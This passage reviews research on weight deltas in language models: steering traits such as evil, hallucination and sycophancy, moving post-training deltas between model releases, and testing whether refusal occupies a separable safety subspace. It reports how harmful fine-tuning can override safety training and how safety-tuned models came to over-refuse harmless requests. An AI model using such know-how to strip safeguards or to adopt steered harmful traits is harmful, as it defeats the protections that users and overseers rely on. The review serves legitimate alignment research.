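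Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared this method, contrastive weight steering, with ordinary task vectors and with their own method, which needs no fine-tuning. They first collect answers from the model when a prompt tells it to show a trait and when a prompt tells it not to. The difference between the average internal activations gives a direction s, scaled to length 1. They then change a matrix W by

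ΔW = α s (Σᵢ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ)ᵀ,

where μ is the average input to the matrix, and σᵢ and vᵢ are W's singular values and input directions. The signs ensure that an average input always pushes the output towards s. The edit has rank 1, and its norm is α times that of W.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the trait score out of 100, as judged by another language model, followed by accuracy on GSM8K. In the subtraction rows, the model was prompted to show the trait.

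| Edit | No edit | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Training-free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evil | 0 / 77% | 96 / 60% | 91 / 74% | 63 / 76% |
| Add hallucination | 17 / 77% | 95 / 76% | 99 / 36% | 99 / 73% |
| Add sycophancy | 4 / 77% | 90 / 76% | 87 / 77% | 95 / 75% |
| Subtract evil | 95 / 77% | 9 / 76% | 2 / 77% | 0.5 / 77% |
| Subtract hallucination | 98 / 77% | 26 / 76% | 3 / 0.3% | 2 / 79% |
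| Subtract sycophancy | 92 / 77% | 32 / 77% | 25 / 78% | 15 / 77% |

All three methods can strengthen a trait and, with the sign reversed, suppress it. The side effects are harder to predict. Subtracting hallucination by contrastive steering destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%. Most of the damage would have gone unnoticed with a multiple-choice test alone. Perin and colleagues chose each method's strength for adding traits and reversed the sign to subtract them, so a weaker subtraction might have avoided the collapse in arithmetic.

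Combining edits worsened the side effects of the fine-tuned methods. With all three traits subtracted from Llama, GSM8K accuracy was 33% for task vectors and 1.5% for contrastive steering, compared with 79% for the training-free edits. The combined training-free edits kept all three trait scores below 2, although answers to the sycophancy prompts became noticeably less coherent.

The traits are not independent. Subtracting only hallucination from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its evil score from 70 to 0.02 and its sycophancy score from 65 to 7. The edits may combine well partly because they push in similar directions, so their success in combination is poor evidence that each trait has its own mechanism. The effects were also much smaller on independent tests. For example, subtracting hallucination from Llama raised its TruthfulQA accuracy only from 37.6% to 39.2%.

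### A direction without a location

The training-free edits can be very small. To make Llama humorous, Perin and colleagues changed the attention-output matrices in six layers by 4% of their norm each, which raised the trait score from 0.05 to 79. The edit contains no new knowledge of how to be funny. Its direction came from the model's own activations when it was prompted to be humorous, and the edit makes the model act that way without the prompt.

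Perin and colleagues could change the traits they tested by editing more than one part of the network. When they edited four layers at a time, the middle layers worked best, but the last layers also had a clear effect. Editing the MLP matrices worked too, though less well and with more damage to coherence.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can counteract the effect of a weight edit on behaviour without removing the edit. The study built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the steered behaviour largely disappeared, yet fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the original edit on average, and never more than 2%. The new changes affected the steering direction more than random directions, but they were nearly orthogonal to the change that would have undone the edit.

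A task vector specifies a change to every weight, so adding or subtracting it can control a behaviour even if no group of neurons is responsible for that behaviour alone. More than one direction in weight space can correspond to the same behaviour, as the two SFT runs with different seeds showed. We can't tell from successful arithmetic alone whether post-training consists of many small adjustments to a pretrained network or of changes to separate mechanisms with little effect on each other, because we would expect the deltas to add cleanly in both cases.

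## Can a weight delta be moved to another model?

Adding a delta to the base model it came from rebuilds the post-trained model. A transplant adds it to a different model, usually a later release of the same base or a version with further pretraining. If A is the original base model, A′ its post-trained version and B the recipient, the transplanted model has the weights

θ_B + (θ_A′ − θ_A).

Moving a weight delta takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, with no training. The result, θ_B + (θ_A′ − θ_A), can be reordered as θ_A′ + (θ_B − θ_A), which is the old post-trained model plus the difference between the two base models. If the base models hardly differ, the result is almost the old post-trained model, so its success is weak evidence that the delta transfers. The test is more informative when B has learned something that A did not know.

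### Instruction following in another language

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to build chat models for languages with little instruction data. They trained the base version of Llama 2 13B on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the chat vector, which is the weights of Meta's Llama 2 Chat minus those of the original base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 examples generated by GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave the answers to 80 translated questions scores out of 10. The last two columns of the table show results on a separate set of Chinese safety prompts.

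| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe answers (insult prompts) | Safety answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| Chinese model + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 62.6% |
| Chinese model, fine-tuned, + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on Chinese, fine-tuned | 6.46 | 13.0% | 99.9% |

The chat vector worked better than fine-tuning, even though GPT-4 did the grading and had also generated the fine-tuning data. The last two rows combine the same ingredients in a different order, and adding the chat vector last gave the better result. Huang and colleagues suggest that further training on Chinese weakens the chat abilities of Llama 2 Chat. That seems likely, since training a model to predict ordinary text does nothing to preserve them.

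The main failure was that transplanted models often answered in English. With the full chat vector, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which other developers had adapted to Chinese, answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The delta evidently contains a tendency to answer in English as well as the chat behaviour. Scaling weakens both, so this experiment can't show whether they are stored separately in the weights. Fine-tuning on Chinese before adding the vector solved the problem. Half the chat vector then gave a score of 7.89, with every answer in Chinese.

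### One transplant from start to finish

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, applied the weight changes from one Llama release's post-training to the next release. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.0 8B from those of Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, added the unscaled difference to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the result without further training.

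Post-training raised Llama 3.0's GSM8K score from 55.6% to 81.1%, a gain of 25.5 points. If that gain carried over exactly, the transplant would raise Llama 3.1's score from 56.6% to 82.1%. The actual score was 79.8%. The table repeats this calculation for all six tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Expected | Transplant | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
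| MATH | 19.3 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.2 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 31.1 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 36.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The transplant turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the resulting model beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on GPQA, but the lead is only 1.3 points. On MATH, where the two Instruct models differ most, it did about as well as Llama 3.0 Instruct and far worse than Llama 3.1 Instruct.

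In the reverse transplant, adding the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, well above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0's own Instruct version. The two base models score almost the same on this test, so most of the newer Instruct model's advantage in mathematics must come from its delta.

The gains from each stage of post-training also transfer. Tülu 3 8B, trained from Llama 3.1, scored 76.2% on GSM8K after SFT, 84.1% after DPO and 87.9% after RL. When Lin and colleagues added the accumulated delta from each stage to Llama 3.0, it scored 71.8%, 81.1% and 85.1%. RL added 3.8 points in the original model and 4.0 in the recipient, but this doesn't show that the RL delta would work without the SFT and DPO deltas.

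Deltas for a single language gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on three languages and moved each delta to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala, accuracy fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The Turkish gain may partly reflect answer format, since the starting score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

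### What the recipient contributes

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta made the same transplant from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 12 tests, the 70B transplant scored 75.9%, the older Llama 3 Instruct 76.2% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 80.1%. The researchers report that the transplant reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance, but Llama 3 Instruct did too. Moving the delta to the newer base model therefore gave no overall benefit at 70B, and only about one point at 8B.

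Cao and colleagues also compared the transplants' scores with the scores expected if gains carried over exactly. The expected scores explained over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because some tests are easy for every competent model and others are hard for all of them. On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, the 70B transplant's expected score was 60.6%, but it scored 82.9%, close to Llama 3 Instruct's 85.2%.

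The calculation fails here because a base model's score can be a poor measure of its ability. The 70B base models scored 4.4% and 1.3% on GSM8K, which is implausibly low for models of that size and probably means they did not answer in the required format. If so, some of the large gains from transplants must come from better formatting.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly that the recipient model contributes knowledge. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models of two sizes on an invented biography of a neuroscientist named Dr. Fantasy, then added an existing chat delta. Both models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him correctly, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none. The facts could not have come from the delta, so the models were combining its chat behaviour with knowledge the base models had learned from the biography. However, the 8B model lost some other abilities,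 and its score on a second tool-use test fell from 67.9% to 56.5%.

Cao and colleagues also measured the angles between deltas. The cosine between the delta of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the delta of DeepSeek's reasoning model built on the same base is close to zero. The deltas of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct are noticeably similar, although they start from different releases. Cao and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared post-training data.

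In vectors this large, only the similarity is informative. That similarity would be very unlikely if Llama 3.1 had started from new random weights, so it is good evidence that the two base models share an ancestor. It also helps explain why the transplant works, since Meta's own training of Llama 3.1 moved the weights partly in the same direction. But Meta probably reused both methods and data, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

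### Moving reasoning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what RL adds. They took two versions of Qwen2.5, one trained on GSM8K problems with SFT and one with GRPO, and subtracted the first from the second:

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

If the GRPO run started from the SFT model, v is the RL delta. If both runs started separately from the same base, v is the RL delta minus the SFT delta, and adding it would partly reverse the effects of SFT. The description of the two models fits either case.

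Adding v to the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7%, and adding it to the 7B model raised accuracy from 55.3% to 58.9%. Zbeeb and colleagues highlight larger gains of about 5 points, but those include the effect of the instruction "Think step by step", which the unmodified models did not get. The starting scores also look low, since Altaf measured 62% for Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model with less than a tenth as many parameters as the 7B model. Better formatting could therefore account for some of the gain.

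Subtracting v lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 12 points, to 33.4%, which Zbeeb and colleagues take as strong evidence that v contains reasoning ability. They did not compare v with a random vector of the same size. Altaf's random delta almost destroyed a small model's arithmetic, so the 12-point drop doesn't show that v's direction is special. All the results come from single runs.

Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, used a reasoning model trained with SFT instead. The model, s1-32B, learned from 1,000 examples of long reasoning. They added its delta to EZO, a Japanese model from the Qwen family, and tested it on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. EZO's correct answers rose from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. With the delta at half strength, EZO solved 7 in Japanese and 13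 in English.

The improvement is large, but the grading was lenient. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a long chain of reasoning contains many of them, so some of the extra correct answers may be chance matches. The transplant also scored slightly higher than s1-32B itself, which got 9 and 14, but a difference of one or two problems in a single run is very weak evidence that it is better.

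### When the models have drifted apart

A delta should become harder to move as the recipient trains further from the shared ancestor. Lin and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each delta to the other four. The table gives GSM8K accuracy. The first three columns are checkpoints from general pretraining, and the last two are from midtraining.

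| Source of the delta | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps | 929,000 steps | Midtraining, 6,000 steps | Midtraining, 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 300,000 steps | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| 600,000 steps | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| 929,000 steps | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Midtraining, 6,000 steps | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
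| Midtraining, 12,000 steps | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer between the two midtraining checkpoints worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. Deltas from the two earliest checkpoints lowered the midtrained models' accuracy from about 65% to between 17% and 28%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best if the two models are linearly connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the transfer scores and did not measure the loss along those lines.

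They also conclude that stronger models make better use of transplanted deltas. But the two strongest models in this experiment are also very close to each other, so the effects of strength and closeness are hard to separate. Strength alone isn't enough, because the last checkpoint did worst with deltas from the earliest checkpoints.

Even a harmful transplant can be a useful starting point for more training. The last checkpoint scored 19.6% with the earliest delta, but after fine-tuning it reached 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning without a transplant. All 20 combinations beat direct fine-tuning on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and their learning curves rise faster in the cases Lin and colleagues plot. But the comparison favours the transplants, because they benefit from two rounds of fine-tuning on the same examples, one in the source model and one in the recipient. Direct fine-tuning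 for twice as long would show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

### Matching neurons before the transfer

When two models have the same architecture but different random starting weights, neurons at the same position in each model don't correspond. Re-basin methods try to fix this by reordering one model's neurons to line up with similar neurons in the other, then reordering the delta in the same way.

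Suppose model A has the toy matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and its delta has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its rows are (0, 4) and (3, 0). To match the neurons, we sum the dot products of the paired rows. Pairing them in their existing order gives 0 + 0 = 0, while swapping them gives 9 + 16 = 25, so the swap is the better match. Swapping the delta's rows gives (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and adding these to B gives (0.1, 4.2) and (3.2, 0.1), which are the fine-tuned rows of A in B's order.

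Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, extended this to attention. Treating all the heads of a block as one matrix can mix neurons from different heads, which changes what the model computes. Their method therefore first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which don't depend on the order of the neurons. It then matches neurons within each pair. Rinaldi and colleagues report that this lets them move fine-tuning to new releases of vision and text models without training or data.

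The method has three weaknesses. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time and may settle on a poor match. Singular values are a crude way to identify a head, because two heads can have the same singular values and do different things. Finally, reordering can't help if model B has no neuron like the one the delta changes.

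### Different vocabularies and sizes

Some deltas can't be added whole to the recipient, because two matrices must have the same shape to be added. This often happens when developers adapt a model to another language and add new tokens to its vocabulary. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They left out the token embeddings and the output layer, multiplied the rest of the delta by 0.5, and added it to Breeze. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version.

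In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) adapt a chat model to a new language without using a base version, which models such as Phi-4 lack. They train the chat model directly on text in the new language, merge the result with the original chat model, and copy back the original weights of the special tokens that mark conversation turns. They report better chat and instruction following than with a chat vector.

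Moving a delta between models of different sizes requires a more indirect approach. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) removed about half the layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained the shortened model to imitate the full one. They then added the change in weights from this training to post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B that they had shortened in the same way, and put some of the original layers back to produce models of intermediate sizes. The delta therefore moves only between networks of the same shape, and it contains the repair of a shortened model, not the effects of post-training.

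To see when this works, Zhou and colleagues also trained each shortened post-trained model separately and compared its delta with the transplanted one. The cosine similarity was 0.73 to 0.75 for four ordinary chat or hybrid models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, where transfer was reliable. It was 0.57 and 0.64 for two models that reason at length, where transfer was partly reliable, and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where transfer was unreliable. The deltas had nearly the same size in every case.

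This pattern is partly true by construction. If the cosine were 1 and the sizes were equal, the transplant would be identical to the separately trained model. Nikolich and colleagues found nearly orthogonal deltas with practically the same effect, so a low cosine doesn't guarantee failure. Using the cosine to predict success also requires the training run that the transplant was meant to avoid.

### Does a successful transplant reveal a mechanism?

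We would expect a weight delta to transfer if it added a self-contained mechanism, but also if it only made small adjustments to structures inherited from the base model. Suppose neuron 4,012 in a base model helps to end an answer, and post-training doubles its output weights. The neuron still has the same role in a close descendant of the base model, so adding the delta there strengthens its effect and transfers the behaviour without adding a new mechanism.

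Transfer declines as models drift apart, which fits this account because the neurons that the delta adjusts gradually change their roles. But the decline doesn't rule out the possibility that the delta adds a new mechanism. A new neuron would also have to read from and write to particular directions in the residual stream, and it would stop working if further training changed what those directions represent.

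The asymmetries in the OLMo experiment are more informative, because the distance between two models is the same in both directions and so cannot explain them. On GSM8K, the delta from the end of general pretraining raised the first midtraining checkpoint from 64.5% to 68.6%, but the reverse transplant lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 22.6%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 23.4% in the first direction and fell from 11.4% to 9.8% in the second. Midtraining had greatly improved the model's arithmetic between these two checkpoints, so a natural explanation is that the later delta adjusts abilities that the earlier checkpoint did not yet have. The earlier checkpoint could learn the task, since direct fine-tuning brought it to 60.4% on GSM8K.

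Lin and colleagues also took the delta from the complete post-training of OLMo 2 7B and added it to the same checkpoint from the end of general pretraining. GSM8K accuracy rose by 15.8 points, nearly as much as the 18.1 points that post-training had added to the finished base model. Instruction-following scores rose by 52.6 points on both models. Midtraining therefore isn't necessary for every delta to work, and it is unclear why the mathematics-only delta failed while the broader one succeeded. They also added the broader delta to what seems to be a checkpoint from the very start of pretraining, which scored near chance. It brought no clear improvement on any test and lowered several scores to almost zero. Post-training evidently depends on some, though not all, of what a model learns in pretraining.

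A better test would use recipients that are equally far from the source model but differ in one relevant ability. For example, an experimenter could train one copy of a base model to lose its arithmetic and another to lose something unrelated, then add the same mathematics delta to both. If the delta restored arithmetic in the first copy, it would have to contain much of that skill. If it helped only the second, it would depend on abilities the recipient already had. Repeating the test with only a small part of the delta, such as its late layers, would show whether that part is enough to transfer the behaviour.

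## Do refusal and the assistant's character have their own part of the weight delta?

Refusal is probably the best candidate for a mechanism added by post-training, because post-trained models often decline requests in nearly the same words each time. The strongest version of this view is that post-training installs a detector for disallowed requests, which switches the model into a refusing character. Several studies have found that refusal in a finished model depends on a small number of activation directions or weights. This is consistent with the view, but post-training may not have created those directions or weights.

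If refusal and the assistant's character have their own part of the weight delta, that part should respond to disallowed requests and hardly at all to others. It should write its output where the old weights did not, so that later layers can distinguish the new signal. Copying it into the base model should make that model refuse. Before this change, the base model should have neither the detector for disallowed requests nor the character that refuses them.

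### A safety delta in an artificial language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested the first two predictions on a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on text from an artificial grammar. Each prompt combined operations with the symbols to apply them to. Whether a prompt counted as unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe prompts with one fixed symbol representing refusal, and safe prompts as before. Jain and colleagues tried SFT, DPO and unlearning, which also pushes the model away from the unwanted answers.

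Their argument depends on the null space, which here means the output directions that a matrix never produces. Suppose we give the toy matrix from earlier a third output that is always zero, so its rows are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). Safe prompts arrive as (1, 0) and unsafe ones as (0, 1), and safety training adds a delta with rows (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2).

| Input | Output before | Output after |
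|---|---|---|
| Safe, (1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Unsafe, (0, 1) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 2) |

The third output was unused before and is now nonzero only for unsafe prompts, so later layers can use it to detect them. A delta that only strengthened the first two rows could not produce this signal.

In the last two blocks of the small transformer, the output directions of the first MLP matrix's delta lay mostly in the null space of the earlier weights, far more so than after further training on ordinary instructions. The delta's strongest input directions responded to unsafe prompts, with a response close to zero for safe ones. The delta also barely responded to unsafe prompts that got past the safety training, as one would expect if a detector had missed them. Enlarging the delta made the SFT version refuse more reliably without harming its answers to safe prompts.

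### How surprising is the result?

The null-space result is weaker than it looks because the shape of the matrix explains much of it, as with the null part of Qi and colleagues' deltas. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so about 75% of a random delta's energy would fall in the null space. Jain and colleagues plot the length of each output direction's component there, with 1 as the maximum, and for a random direction that length would be about 0.87.

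The comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, since the delta from that training had the same shape and stayed closer to the directions already in use. But the model had already learned those instructions, whereas refusing was new to it. Training on a new, harmless task would show whether the difference is related to safety.

The delta's stronger effect on unsafe prompts also has a simple explanation. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the input. The model already answered safe prompts correctly, so their error signals were small, and the delta came almost entirely from unsafe prompts. Any training that changes the answers to only one kind of input should produce a delta specific to that kind. Real post-training changes the answers to nearly every prompt, so there is less reason to expect such a specific delta from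 it.

Jain and colleagues could check the null-space result on only one pair of real models, Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The delta between them mixes instruction training with safety training, and Meta had not released a version with only instruction training for comparison, so the result is weak evidence about safety. Most of the delta's output directions had large null-space components, but a random direction would score about 0.79 because Llama's gate and up matrices expand 4,096 numbers to 11,008. They also found that chat training had changed the activations for unsafe prompts more than those for safe ones, as expected in a model that has learned to refuse unsafe prompts.

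### Can refusal be trained as a separate patch?

A cleaner test on real models is to start from an instruct model and train it only on safety data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one safety test and scores on two tests of other abilities.

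| Model and training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| + LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| + full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| + LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| + full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

With LoRA, refusal improves a great deal while the other abilities hardly change, so it behaves much like a separate patch. Mou and colleagues also report that the LoRA deltas are largely orthogonal to the directions of the original weights, while the deltas from full fine-tuning overlap more with those directions. Some of the damage from full fine-tuning came from the model refusing harmless requests, so its collapse on MMLU doesn't mean that it had lost its knowledge.

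Like other LoRA results, this shows that a compact delta can be enough, but it doesn't show that ordinary post-training produces one. The delta from full fine-tuning was less separate and less specific. The starting models could already refuse, so the patch may only have strengthened an existing tendency.

### Copying part of the delta

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested separability more directly by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without the safety training and counting how often the hybrid refused. One pair was DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model and RealSafe-R1-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned from it on about 15,000 safety examples. The other pair was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained descendant. For each pair, they used 90 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered,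 so copying the whole delta would give 90 refusals.

| Part copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 63 | 42 |
| All attention matrices | 17 | 5 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 30 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 2 |
| First five layers | 6 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 21 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 0 |

The MLP matrices account for more of the refusal than the attention matrices do, but they also hold about four to seven times as many weights, so some advantage is expected. The parts evidently depend on one another, since none of the five-layer pieces came close to restoring refusal, and in the Llama pair the two halves of the network produced 32 refusals separately but 90 together.

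Tests on smaller sets of weights showed some localisation. When Zong and colleagues copied a safety-trained model's MLP matrices four layers at a time, the same block in the middle of the network increased refusals most in all six searches. But in five of the six, adding more blocks could reduce refusals. A self-contained detector would not behave this way, because weights from other layers should not affect it.

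The MLP part also caused some refusals of harmless requests. Zong and colleagues tested 30 harmless prompts that RealSafe wrongly refused but its partner answered, and the hybrid with RealSafe's MLP matrices refused 11 of them. The Llama hybrid refused none, but that test had only five prompts.

### Is there a safety subspace?

Some methods for keeping a model safe during later fine-tuning assume that safety occupies a fixed set of directions in the weights, which developers can protect. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

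They took the SVD of each matrix's alignment delta (the aligned model minus its base) and kept the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. They then trained the aligned model further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new delta that lay along those directions:

Δ_kept = UₖUₖᵀΔ_new

If the strongest alignment directions were about safety, they should matter for the harmful delta but not for the mathematics delta. Ponkshe and colleagues compared them with two controls, k of the alignment delta's directions chosen at random and directions taken from a random matrix. All three sets kept about the same share of the new delta's energy.

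The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after training on mathematics. The harm score is for the models trained on harmful answers and runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. "Random" is the first control.

| Model | Accuracy, no delta → full delta | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harm, no delta → full delta | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
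|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The strongest directions made the harmful delta more effective in all five models and the mathematics delta more effective in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad. This fits the DPO experiment, in which swapping half the labels hardly changed the strongest directions.

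The effect was uneven in Llama 2 7B, though. The strongest quarter kept 36% of the increase in harm and a random quarter kept 10%, while for mathematics the figures were 40% and 30%. The alignment directions may therefore have had some extra connection to harmfulness in that model, but the comparison is rough because the accuracies are rounded to whole points.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the alignment directions as a filter. They trained on mathematics mixed with a minority of harmful examples, then removed the part of the delta along those directions. The filter could not reduce harmfulness without also reducing mathematical ability. Testing about every third layer separately in Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the same result.

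### Which deltas resemble each other?

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. If it did, training a model to be safe and training it to be harmful should both change that subspace, in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the deltas in pairs. For each delta they took the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of its energy, as the columns of a matrix Q, and computed

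overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 for unrelated subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The level expected by chance is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the dimension of the space, and it can be high. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are two planes that share one line, which gives an overlap of 0.5, but two random planes in three dimensions overlap by 0.67 on average.

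All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the safety and harmful deltas were never the most similar pair. With the companies' aligned models, the mathematics and harmful deltas overlapped most. With models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained only for safety, the mathematics and safety deltas did. The pattern also held for a small Llama model that they trained for safety with DPO.

The first result may partly reflect the experimental design, because the mathematics and harmful runs started from the same model and used the same settings, while the alignment delta came from a company's much longer training. This difference can't explain the second result, but the safety delta in that experiment was weak. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's post-training lowered it to 1.74.

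A low overlap doesn't rule out a separate safety mechanism either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* found that later training can cancel the effect of a weight edit while leaving nearly all of the edit in place. Harmful training could likewise override a refusal mechanism by changing weights elsewhere in the network.

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces, so they could have missed a mechanism that depends on combinations of neurons crossing a threshold. Their formulas also compare only the deltas' output directions, while Jain and colleagues' evidence for a detector was mostly about input directions, which determine what a delta responds to. Two deltas could have the same output directions and still respond to entirely different prompts, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

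*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared whole deltas instead of output directions. For each of several subjects, it trained one LoRA adapter on the subject alone and another with safety data added, then took the difference between the two as the safety correction. Corrections for different subjects had a cosine similarity of only 0.028, although they had similar effects on the model's activations. No single weight change could therefore serve as the correction for every adapter. But adapters that differ only in random seed can also be nearly orthogonal, so the low similarity doesn't show that different subjects need different kinds of safety correction.

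### Refusal before safety training

If the base model can already refuse, post-training doesn't have to build refusal from nothing. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a "refusal circuit" in three models, including the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They froze the weights and gave every row of the MLP matrices an on/off switch. They then optimised the switches so that the rows left on would produce refusals, with a penalty for each row kept.

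The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the rows. On harmful requests from a different dataset, the intact models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of the time, and the isolated circuits always refused.

The refusals of the intact base models are good evidence that some refusal predates safety training. They may come from chat transcripts in the pretraining data, or from instruction data in midtraining. The perfect score of the isolated circuits is less informative. Llama-3-8B has about a million such rows, and choosing which ones to keep is itself a form of training. The search used only examples in which refusing was right. Yu, Huang and colleagues don't report how the circuits answer harmless requests, and a network that refuses everything would also score 100%. Running the same search for a behaviour that base models never show would show how much of a behaviour the search can create.

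Independent searches on the same model also found different circuits. Their average overlap was 0.26, measured as the rows in both circuits divided by the rows in either. For circuits of equal size, about 41% of the rows in one also appear in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005, so some rows matter more than others, but many different small sets of rows can produce refusals.

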